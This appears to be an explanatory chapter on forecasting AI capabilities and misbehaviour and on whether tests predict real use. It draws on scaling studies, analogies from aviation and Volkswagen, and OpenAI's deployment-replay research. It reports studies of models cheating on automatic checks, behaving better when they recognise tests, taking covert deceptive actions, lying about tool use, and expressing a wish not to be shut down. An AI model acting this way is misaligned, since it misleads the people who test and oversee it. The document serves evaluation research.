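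OpenAI had some early success predicting GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth as much computation, and registered its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

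Later researchers disagreed about how often such predictions work. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, was very noisy or showed no trend. Results on the same task could also differ between studies. Performance on a test of common sense followed a smooth curve in one set of experiments and an irregular one in another, which used different models and a different number of answer choices.

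Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, were more optimistic. Most earlier methods predicted the loss from the computing and then the test score from the loss, so the errors from each step added up. These researchers, at Apple, predicted the score directly:

−ln Q = A/C^α

Q is accuracy, adjusted so that guessing counts as zero, C is the amount of computing, and A and α are constants for each test. If Q rises from 50% to 60% when computing increases tenfold, the formula gives 69% after another tenfold increase. The group fitted the formula to smaller models and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computing. The average error over 12 tests was 2.0 percentage points. The error was 0.5 points on a science quiz and 5.6 on school mathematics problems. On a difficult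 programming test it was 1.5 points, which was 13% of the true score because scores were so low.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the fixed formula with a small neural network trained on the histories of 144 training runs, including the probabilities each model assigned to individual tokens. Given the first 20% of a new run, the network predicted scores on 66 tasks for the rest of the run with an average error of 1.99 points. A standard formula had an error of 3.56 points, even with the true future loss as an input. The ranges that the network predicted would contain 80% of the results contained 77.6%. On unfamiliar model families, the older formulas made errors about four times as large as on familiar ones.

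These results are useful, but they cover only models with up to 17 billion parameters, and a developer has to start a training run before using the second method. Krajewski's group fitted its formula only to scores at least 5 points above chance, and OpenAI used only problems that each of its smaller models could sometimes solve. Developers therefore cannot use either method to predict an ability that no small model has.

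These forecasts also predict only the results of pre-training, so they leave out gains from post-training and from letting a model do more computing before it answers. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from these two sources. A two-point average error on quizzes is weak evidence of how far off a forecast could be for a frontier model with tools.

### Trend lines across releases

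Forecasters can extend a trend line through the results of models that developers have already released, instead of training small models. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, does this for hacking. It estimates how long each of its test tasks would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, called the model's *time horizon*. The time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes.

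In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gave a similar figure. In February 2026 AISI revised the estimate to 4.7 months, using models released since late 2024. In a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the old rate and about 94 minutes at the new one.

Two more models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that it was unclear whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. The institute had checked the 4.7-month estimate by leaving out one model at a time, which gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This check measured how much the estimate depended on any one past model, but it could not establish whether the next models would follow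 the same trend.

By then the tests were also becoming too easy. The longest task in AISI's set would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed its token limit. Six tasks are too few to show how reliable a model is on long tasks in general. A model that could solve 61% of such tasks would still solve all six in about one out of 20 random sets of six.

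AISI kept the limit of 2.5 million tokens for its trend line because success rates without it were too high to calculate a horizon. The limit makes the models comparable but understates what they can do. It also means that a new record depends on how efficiently a model uses tokens as well as on how good it is at hacking.

METR had the same problem with its software tasks. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task the model can complete half the time. AISI calculated from METR's data that the horizon for 80% success was doubling every 4.2 months. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Developers and governments therefore lost a clear measure of the trend just as models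 became able to do long pieces of work on their own.

A model's place on the trend line can also change between versions. AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview on a simulated industrial network that no model had broken through before, and it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Within weeks, the earlier version's result was no longer an accurate measure of the model's ability.

### Forecasting propensity

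Predicting that a model will be able to hack a network is not enough to predict whether it will do so without being asked. The two predictions are easy to confuse because a model can misbehave only in ways that are within its abilities.

Suppose a small model notices a flaw in its automatic checks on 1% of tasks and exploits it in half of those cases, so it cheats on 0.5% of tasks. A larger model notices the flaw on 80% of tasks but exploits it in only 10% of those cases, so it cheats on 8%. The larger model cheats sixteen times as often even though its propensity to exploit a flaw it has noticed is five times lower. Extrapolating the overall cheating rate from small models would miss both changes. Testers can measure propensity separately by telling each model about the flaw and recording how often the model exploits it.

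Some unwanted tendencies do change smoothly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI trained language models to please an automatic judge, and used a second, larger judge to represent what people really wanted. During reinforcement learning, the second judge's score followed the formula

R = d(α − β ln d)

where R is the gain in score and d measures how far training has moved the model's outputs from where they began. The score rises at first, then falls as the model exploits the first judge's mistakes. If α is three times β, for example, it peaks when d is about 7.4 and is back where it started when d is about 20. The constants changed smoothly with the size of the first judge, so a developer could estimate them from small experiments. But the second judge was also a model, and real users may object to things that neither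 judge would notice.

Flattery also increased with model size in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, by Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic (2022). When users described themselves and their opinions, the largest models (52 billion parameters) matched the user's view in more than 90% of answers to questions about philosophy and AI research. The tendency was about as strong before reinforcement learning as after it, so the researchers could have predicted it from the pre-trained models. However, more reinforcement learning made models more likely to give answers expressing a desire not to be shut down.

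Other trends have reversed. In 2021, researchers introduced TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and found that larger models were generally less truthful. But Wei and his colleagues report that the smaller versions of Gopher did no better than chance on the test, while the largest scored more than 20 points above chance. GPT-4 reversed a decline in scores on Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds instead of its outcome. Both tests depend partly on ability, so these reversals are weaker evidence about propensity than they first appear.

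Reinforcement learning can also produce a bad strategy abruptly as networks get larger. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt trained networks of different sizes to control some of the cars in simulated traffic. They rewarded a high average speed, although the real aim was short journeys. Small networks let their cars join the motorway, but larger ones learned to stop their own cars so that the others could drive faster, which raised the average speed and made journeys much longer. The small networks behaved well only because they had not found the strategy that earned more reward, so their behaviour could not be used to predict what the larger ones would do.

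For this reason, a developer who wants to forecast propensity needs to give small models the same later training as the large one, with the same kinds of reward. The developer can also teach the small models about loopholes they would not find alone, as Anthropic did in its 2025 experiment on cheating. Even then, a new training method can change the result, as emergent misalignment showed. Very rare behaviour also requires a different calculation.

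OpenAI said in 2023 that it planned to register predictions for a range of capabilities before training large models, and hoped other developers would do the same. A developer could do this for propensity too, by training models of three or four sizes and predicting how often the next one will cheat.

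## Making tests resemble use

Testing the finished product avoids the errors of extrapolating from a smaller version. But the tester still has to predict that the product will behave in use as it did in the test, and careful engineers have sometimes been wrong about that.

### The judgement behind a test result

The sociologist Trevor Pinch examined this prediction in *Testing—One, Two, Three ... Testing!* (1993). He drew on Donald MacKenzie's research into the accuracy of nuclear missiles, and John Downer (2009), in *Epistemological Chicken*, made a similar case about jet engines. Put together, their argument has five steps:

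1. People test a machine to find out how it will behave at another time and place.
2. The test always differs from that other situation, partly because engineers simplify it on purpose. They could not tell what had caused a result if they left everything uncontrolled.
3. The result therefore carries over only if the test and real use are alike in the respects that affect it.
4. The test does not show which respects those are, so engineers have to judge this from theory, experience or other tests.
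5. Those other tests also differ from real use, so relying on them takes a further judgement of the same kind.

MacKenzie's example was the American long-range missile, which the Air Force tested by firing it west from California to Kwajalein, an atoll in the Pacific. In a war, the missiles would have flown north over the Arctic. Critics said that differences in gravity along the northern route might push them off target. Defenders replied that they had measured the Earth's gravity and could correct for it. Both sides could accept every measurement made at Kwajalein and still disagree, because their dispute was about the fourth step. The Air Force could not settle it with a test on the northern route, because that would have meant firing a missile at the Soviet Union.

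Downer concludes that the gap between the laboratory and the world is "unbridgeable", and that we cannot really know a complex machine until we have long experience of it. The five steps support the claim that no test can prove its own relevance, but they do not make every judgement of likeness equally doubtful. Measurements of gravity are a much better reason to trust the Kwajalein results than an unexamined assumption. Downer also accepts that modern air travel is safe and that engines routinely swallow birds without trouble. In practice, then, the useful question is what evidence supports a particular judgement.

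### Firing birds at jet engines

Before the Federal Aviation Administration approves a new jet engine, the manufacturer bolts one to an outdoor stand, runs it at high power and fires dead birds into it from a compressed-air cannon. *§ 33.76 Bird ingestion*, in the online edition of American federal regulations (eCFR), sets the current requirements. An engine with an inlet of 2.3 square metres, for example, has to take a single bird of about 6 pounds. It may stop afterwards, but it must not catch fire or throw broken blades through its casing. It also has to take six smaller birds within about a second, the heaviest weighing 2.5 pounds, then keep running for 20 minutes without a lasting loss of more than a quarter of its thrust.

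Downer describes disputes over almost every choice in these tests. The rules give the bird's weight but not its species. Testers often use chickens, which are cheap but rarely get sucked into jet engines outside tests. They prefer freshly killed birds, because a badly thawed one may contain ice or have dried out. After an American Airlines engine sucked in a cormorant in 2004, the airline's spokesperson blamed the damage on the bird's being "chunkier, meatier" than others. This was reasonable, because each fan blade cuts a slice off the bird, and a denser bird makes a heavier slice. The rules now also allow manufacturers to use approved artificial objects, which make tests easier to compare but are less like any real bird. Even a test with a real chicken, though, does not fully reproduce a strike by a different bird.

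The tests may also use too few birds. The small-bird test uses at most 16, but one airliner left 430 dead starlings on a runway at Dallas. Large birds such as geese also fly in flocks, but the rules have never required a test with several of them. In 2007 the FAA added a test for larger flocking birds, partly because their populations were growing, according to the Federal Register (2013). This test uses only one bird and does not apply to engines with inlets smaller than 2.5 square metres.

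Critics also wanted the birds fired faster. The cannon usually fires them at 200 knots, roughly an airliner's speed at take-off and landing, but aircraft may fly at 250 knots below 10,000 feet. The FAA answered that firing the birds faster could make the test easier, because 200 knots was more likely to produce the highest stress at the weakest point of the blade. The Air Line Pilots Association called this an unproven assumption. The fact that engines had passed at 200 knots could not settle the disagreement.

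Where engineers aimed the bird in an engine test turned out to matter more than it had seemed. On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of Canada geese about 2,800 feet above New York. At least two birds went into each engine, both engines lost their thrust, and the pilots landed on the Hudson River. The birds had damaged the engine cores, the inner part behind the fan where the fuel burns. The standard test did include a bird aimed at the core, but with the engine at full power, whereas Flight 1549's fans were turning at about 82% of full speed.

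The FAA's *Medium Flocking Bird Test at Climb Condition* (2023) explains that a fast fan flings a bird's remains outwards, away from the core. More of the bird goes into the core at lower fan speeds and higher airspeeds. Testing at full power was therefore severe for the fan blades but mild for the core behind them. Blades had also become wider since the FAA introduced the test in 2000. A wider blade stays in contact with the bird for longer and throws it further out, so the test had become a poorer check on the core even though its wording had not changed.

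In 2023, fourteen years after the accident, the FAA added a test at the lowest fan speed expected during a climb. The bird travels at 261 knots, and testers aim it so that as much of it as possible enters the engine core. The fan speed is now more realistic, but the bird is still too light. It weighs 2.5 pounds and has about 10,000 joules of kinetic energy, while an eight-pound goose struck at Flight 1549's speed has about 27,000. The FAA has not tried to make engines withstand every flock, and Downer agrees that an engine that could would be hopelessly inefficient.

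### The de Havilland Comet

In May 1952 the British de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner to carry passengers. Two Comets broke up in the air in January and April 1954, killing 56 people. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Civil Aircraft Accident* (1955), the report of the public inquiry, shows that the manufacturer knew it was going beyond previous experience and tested the cabin thoroughly. The company also knew that testing had limits. "Every test is to some extent a compromise", the report says in describing the company's approach.

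In flight, the pressure inside a Comet's cabin was about 8.25 pounds per square inch higher than the pressure outside. Engineers called this difference P, and it was roughly 50% greater than in other airliners. The rules required testing the cabin to 1.33P, but de Havilland tested a front section to 2P. It loaded the section to between P and 2P about 30 times, and to slightly more than P another 2,000 times. The company and outside experts believed that a cabin that survived 2P would not fail from fatigue, which is cracking caused by repeated loads too small to break the metal at once.

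By 1953 regulators had begun to doubt this and were drafting rules for fatigue tests. De Havilland applied P to the same front section about 16,000 times before it cracked at the corner of a window. The company planned to use each Comet for 10,000 flights, and none had yet made more than about 800 pressurised flights, so the margin seemed ample.

After the second accident in 1954, investigators put a Comet from the airline's fleet into a tank of water and repeatedly pumped more water into its cabin to imitate the pressure changes of flight. They used water because it hardly compresses, so the cabin would split without exploding. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* gives the number of pressure cycles.

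| Cabin | Times pressurised before it failed |
|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section, previously loaded to 2P | About 16,000, after the 2,000 in the earlier series |
| Airliner in the water tank | About 3,060 (1,230 in flight and 1,830 in the tank) |
| Airliner lost near Elba | 1,290 |
| Airliner lost near Naples | 900 |

The earlier overload had made the test section last longer. Stress was concentrated at the corners of the Comet's squarish windows, and at 2P the metal there stretched permanently. Suppose the stress at a corner would be 40 units at P and 80 at 2P, but the metal begins to stretch permanently at 60. At 2P the stress stops at 60. When the pressure comes off, the stress falls by 80, to −20, which means that the surrounding metal is now squeezing the corner. The next time the cabin reaches P, the stress rises by 40 to only 20, half what it would be in a new aircraft. Cracks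 grow much more slowly when the metal is under less tension. In this example, the compulsory test to 1.33P would have produced a stress of about 53, too low to stretch the metal permanently. De Havilland used the higher pressure as an extra precaution about strength, but this made its evidence about fatigue misleading.

Gun makers had strengthened barrels this way for decades by deliberately overloading them, so the effect was already known. But its relevance to a cabin window was much less obvious before the accidents than it is now.

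Testing only one specimen was another weakness. The inquiry noted that the fatigue lives of nominally identical structures could differ by a factor of nine or more, so even a section that engineers had not already used for strength tests might have lasted far longer than the weakest aircraft in the fleet. From 1956, British rules required a fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not been through strength tests.

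### Volkswagen's emissions software

De Havilland did not know that its test section differed from the airliners, but Volkswagen's engineers deliberately made their diesel cars behave differently in tests. American regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory, where the car's wheels turned on rollers while a driver followed a fixed schedule of speeds. The schedule let regulators compare cars, but it also made the test easy to recognise.

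In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency described the software in a notice of violation. The software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the speed of the car, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When these matched test conditions, the car used its pollution controls fully. On the road, it used them less and emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

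Researchers at West Virginia University had already found the discrepancy by measuring cars' emissions on ordinary roads. In 2014 Gregory Thompson and his colleagues reported that a Volkswagen Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times. A third diesel car, from another manufacturer, stayed within the limit in most driving, so road conditions alone could not explain the difference. The researchers did not need to know how the software worked to find this. Repeating the laboratory test on more cars would have given the same misleading result.

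### When an AI model recognises a test

An AI model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, even without being programmed to. Its training data may include descriptions of well-known tests, and artificial scenarios often contain clues, such as an email that reveals an executive's secret just when the model could use it for blackmail. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*.

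In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham, Giles Edkins and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They asked models to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. They scored the judgements by AUC, the chance that a model will rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human baseline. Both people and models did better on transcripts of models carrying out tasks with tools than on ordinary chats.

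These scores measure whether a model can recognise a test when someone asks it to. To find out whether it does so unprompted, testers can read the reasoning that many models write before they act and count remarks such as "this may be a test". The count misses any recognition the model does not write down.

Neither method shows that recognising a test changes what a model does. Suppose a model behaves well in 99% of the runs in which it mentions a test and in 95% of the others. It might behave better because it has recognised the test, or the tests that are easiest to recognise may also be the ones in which the right action is clearest. To separate these explanations, a tester has to change whether the model takes the situation to be a test while keeping the task the same.

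In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Bronson Schoen, Evgenia Nitishinskaya and colleagues had trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about rules against deception before acting. Its rate of covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from the user, fell from 13% to 0.4% in their tests. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. The researchers therefore altered that reasoning, and found that the model took covert actions less often when the reasoning described the situation as a test and more often when it did not. They concluded that some of the apparent improvement might have come from the model recognising tests.

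This is good evidence that recognising a test affected behaviour in those scenarios, which were designed to tempt a model into deception. It does not show how large the effect would be in ordinary work, and a model may react oddly to reasoning edited by someone else. In the same month, Anthropic tried another approach with Claude Sonnet 4.5, suppressing patterns of activity inside the model that were associated with recognising tests. Misbehaviour increased in some of its tests, which supports the same conclusion.

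If models can recognise tests, comparisons between them can be distorted. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it identifies as tests and 5% of all other cases. It recognises 60% of tests, and mistakes 10% of real use for a test. Its rate of misbehaviour will be 2.6% in tests but 4.6% in real use. Now suppose the next version recognises 95% of tests and is otherwise identical. Its measured rate falls to 1.2%, and its developer may announce that misbehaviour has more than halved, although the rate in real use is still 4.6%. Recognition would not affect the result if the model misbehaved equally often whether or not it identified a case as a test.

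Developers can remove some of the clues that reveal a test, for instance by building tests from real conversations. They should still measure how often the model recognises the test, because a falling rate of misbehaviour is hard to interpret without that figure.

### Answer format and surrounding software

A test can mislead even when the model does not recognise it as a test. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, describes an "evaluation gap", in which results from tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. One reason is that many tests put a short question directly to the model, while people use it through software that may rewrite the question, add tools or combine several answers.

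David Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured the effect of such software on six leading models from February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. He gave each model questions from four tests, on social bias, truthfulness, flattery and whether it refused the right requests. Each model answered the questions directly and through three kinds of software. One let the model reason in steps and use simple tools, and another had a second copy of the model criticise its answer. The third, called map-reduce, split the question into parts, had the model answer each separately and combined the answers. Gringras registered his main hypotheses in advance and analysed 60,112 answers.

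The models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% with the step-by-step software, 75.0% with the critic, and 68.6% with map-reduce. The question format may explain much of the lower rate with map-reduce. Most questions were multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually left out the list of possible answers when it divided up a question. The model then answered the parts without the options, which were included again only at the final step.

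To isolate the effect of format, Gringras asked five of the models 220 matched questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The table shows the percentage of good answers in four of the five groups of questions.

| Test | Multiple-choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Not flattering the user's opinions | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Avoiding social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 79.3% | 85.0% |
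| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

Removing the multiple-choice options from the bias questions lowered the rate of bad answers from 5.7% to 0.8%. A developer could honestly report either figure. The format also changed which model scored highest for resisting flattery. GPT-5.2 led in multiple-choice form and Opus 4.6 led in open-ended form.

These differences may come partly from the scoring, because a program picked out the multiple-choice answers while another AI model judged the open-ended ones. They therefore do not prove that the models behaved more safely in one format. Gringras read the models' answers beside their scores and found an error in one scoring program that had created a false gap of 48 percentage points.

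The averages hid large differences between models. With map-reduce, Opus 4.6's score for resisting flattery fell by 16.8 points, while Meta's Llama 4's score rose by 18.8 on the same questions. Developers therefore cannot measure how software like map-reduce affects one model and use the result to correct another model's score. Gringras had built much of his testing system with Opus 4.6, which might have affected that model's results, but map-reduce still lowered the average by 5.6 points when he excluded Opus 4.6.

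The study covered fairly mild misbehaviour and simple versions of the software, and it did not test whether format changes a model's willingness to deceive or sabotage. Still, a developer who tests a model directly and then sells it inside a map-reduce system has no good reason to expect the same score.

### Questions for a reviewer

Nobody can list every difference between a test and real use. A reviewer can still ask the tester to defend the judgement that the differences do not matter, starting with these questions:

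- Is the tested product the same as the one people will use? For an AI system this includes the instructions, tools and filters around the model as well as its weights. If any of them changed after the test, the reviewer should ask which tests the developer repeated.
- What happened to the product before the test? A model that has trained on the test questions, or on close copies of them, may do better than it would on new ones, much as the overloaded cabin lasted longer than a new one.
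- For each known difference, would real use make the result better or worse? The answer may depend on the failure. A set of extremely harmful requests may be a hard test of whether a model can be talked into helping a criminal, but an easy test of whether it will exceed its instructions during a long, harmless task.
- Could the product recognise the test, and does it behave differently when it does? The tester should report how often recognition occurred and what happened when they changed the clues but kept the task the same.
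- Would another reasonable format or scoring method change the conclusion? The tester can run a sample of questions both ways, and the reviewer should read some of the answers as well as the scores.
- Who disagrees that the test is realistic, and what evidence would settle the matter? The pilots who argued about bird speed knew how aircraft really fly. For an AI system, the equivalent critics may be customers, or the staff who handle complaints.
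- What will someone measure after release to check the judgement? They should choose the measurement before release and, where possible, take it in a way the product cannot distinguish from ordinary use, as the researchers in West Virginia did on the road.

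## Forecasting AI misbehaviour by replaying past conversations

A developer can make a test resemble real use by building it from past conversations. OpenAI does this by taking a real conversation with an earlier model, cutting it off after one of the user's messages, and having an unreleased model write the next reply. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call this method deployment simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They used it to forecast how often new models would misbehave in ChatGPT, and compared the forecasts with counts from real use.

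### How a replay produces a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
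4. The researchers add any important discoveries to their list and fix the instructions that an AI grader will use for each kind. The share of replies that the grader flags is the *predicted rate*.
5. After release, the same grader reads real conversations with the new model. The share it flags is the *realised rate*.

If the grader flags 30 of 200,000 replayed replies, the predicted rate is 15 per 100,000. If the realised rate is 30 per 100,000, the forecast was wrong by a factor of two. A forecast of 60 per 100,000 would have been off by the same factor, because the researchers divide the larger rate by the smaller. Each replay covers a single reply. The researchers tried longer replays in preliminary experiments, but these did not improve the estimates much.

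The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, all in the versions that reason before answering. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying details. They left out business accounts, coding sessions, conversations with attached files and use through other companies' products, so the results cover only part of what people do with these models.

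The graders looked for 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven involved forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing the result of a web search.

The forecast for GPT-5.4 came closest to a real prediction. The team registered it on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved the replay and registered new figures on 20 April. The team did not look at the outcomes until the next day, so it could not have fitted the revised forecast to them, but the new figures came too late to influence the release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

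### Predicting the direction of change

OpenAI already tested new models on difficult prompts taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared this method with replaying past conversations, using nine kinds of forbidden content over three releases. In 13 cases, the real rate of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the difficult prompts.

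The percentages overstate the replay's advantage in this comparison. Three of the difficult prompts' six failures concerned extremism. No model had produced extremist material on those prompts, so the test predicted no direction of change, which the researchers counted as a miss. Without these three cases, the replay was right in 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10, and the two methods disagreed only about help with violent crime, in two of the releases. When the researchers included small changes, the replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

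The replay predicted the wrong direction for only one of the large changes, the one in sexual content for GPT-5.2. It predicted a fall from 56 to 38 per 100,000, but the real rate rose from 53 to 89.

### Predicting the rate

A typical forecast was close to the actual rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the median error at a factor of 1.5. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

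| Behaviour | Real rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools is impressive because the rate had more than tripled, which nobody could have learned from GPT-5.2's record. But assuming that every rate would stay the same would have worked about as well overall. The replay was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The researchers had predicted that the replay would do better than this assumption, and they reported that the evidence did not support this.

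The team scored each forecast by how probable it had made the observed number of cases, which gives common behaviours the most influence. The replay's forecast for made-up facts worsened its average score so much that, without it, the replay would have beaten the assumption of no change. An error in the team's registered data originally hid this. The team had entered GPT-5.2's rate for made-up facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look worse than it was. They corrected the figure after seeing the outcomes.

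Williams and colleagues point out that replay was more accurate than assuming no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but for only 3 of the other 9. Developers most need to know about the large changes. However, grouping behaviours by the size of the change partly guarantees this result, because assuming no change must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group and by less than that in the second. Nobody knows before release which behaviours belong in which group.

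### The largest miss

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had searched for something. This first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers later ran their audit on a replay of that model and found that the audit would have exposed the behaviour before release. This is encouraging, but calculator hacking was fairly easy to find because it was very common in GPT-5.1.

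For GPT-5.4 the replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2:

35.2 / 1.7 ≈ 21

The forecast implied about 12 cases in 700,000 replies, while the real rate implies about 246. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of only 3.2. Suppose OpenAI had decided to delay any model that did this more than 10 times in 100,000 replies. Even after multiplying the forecast by five for safety, it would have expected 8.5 cases per 100,000 and released the model. The median error, a factor of 1.5, is therefore a poor basis for a safety margin, because an occasional error can be more than ten times as large.

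### Errors from the replay and errors from the users

A forecast can be wrong because the replay environment differs from the real product, or because people talk to the new model differently. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers could separate these causes by replaying the model on the openings of its own conversations.

Suppose a new model misbehaves 30 times per 100,000 in real use, but only 10 times per 100,000 when it is replayed on its own conversations. The model and the conversations are the same, so the replay environment has made the rate three times too low. When the new model is replayed on the old model's conversations, it misbehaves 15 times per 100,000, so the older conversations have raised the rate by half. That 15 was the original forecast, and it is wrong by a factor of only two because the errors partly cancel.

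For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, probably including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was that they generated the replies with different software from the real product. They have since corrected this.

Before releasing a new model, a developer can replay the old model on its own past conversations and compare the results with its real record. This is like testing a scale model in a wind tunnel at exactly the conditions the aircraft met in flight, so any difference comes from the test itself. The check can expose a fault shared by every replay, which gives AI developers an advantage over the Shuttle's engineers, who could not detect an error that all their wind tunnels shared. It may miss a fault that affects only something the new model does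 more often than the old one.

The developer could also use the check to correct the forecast. GPT-5.2's harassment rate was 56.0 in real use but 37.6 in the replay. Raising the forecast for GPT-5.4 in the same proportion changes it from 36.5 to about 54, much closer to the real rate of 63.4. But correcting the forecast for non-violent crime in the same way lowers it from 12.0 to 8.0, further from the real rate of 11.4. Such a correction needs to be based on data from more than one release.

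Users' behaviour also affects how often models misbehave. A single model's rates often varied more from week to week than rates did between one model and the next. OpenAI also changed its instructions to the models during these periods, so users may not have caused all the variation. The researchers concluded that recent conversations would probably give better forecasts than conversations from the longer periods they had used.

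### Whether the model recognises the replay

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, so a replay is useful only if the model can't tell it from real use. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional tests. It recognised the conventional tests mostly from obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

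The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about how somebody might grade or monitor it. These appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of cases in two groups of tests for deception and cheating. On every measure, the replay was within a factor of 2.6 of real use.

This is strong evidence that the replays looked natural to GPT-5.2. However, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own past conversations, and a newer model might notice more when an older model wrote the earlier replies.

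In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a reader asked what makes a model mention a test during a replay. Someone suggested that models do this when a tool returns an error or something else unexpected happens, such as a file changing since the model last looked at it, and thought this was why such remarks were rarer in replays than in real use. If so, the low figure partly reflects that less goes wrong in a replay. That would be a drawback, since Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave.

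### Simulated tools for coding agents

A coding agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task to read files, run programs or contact other computers. A developer cannot safely let an unreleased model repeat such a task on live systems, because the model might do the damage that the test is supposed to predict. The researchers therefore had another AI model make up the tools' responses.

They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding tool. The simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses, and network services that it could read but not change. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw a real ending and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. The simulated ending fooled the judge 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, which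 is about what guessing would produce.

When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own sessions, its rates of misbehaviour were also similar to those in the original sessions. Both results are about how realistic the simulation is. A forecast for a new model could still fail if that model used tools in ways the original session did not cover, because the simulator would have less recorded data to draw on.

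### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders cannot repeat the study on OpenAI's private data, so the researchers tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. The researchers replayed 100,000 of the conversations with each of three models. Their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

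These forecasts are good enough to distinguish common problems from rare ones. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that they are much less accurate for behaviour that involves tools or long tasks, with errors for six such behaviours about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they sampled contained at most two user messages, so these conversations are a poor guide to how a model behaves when it works alone for hours.

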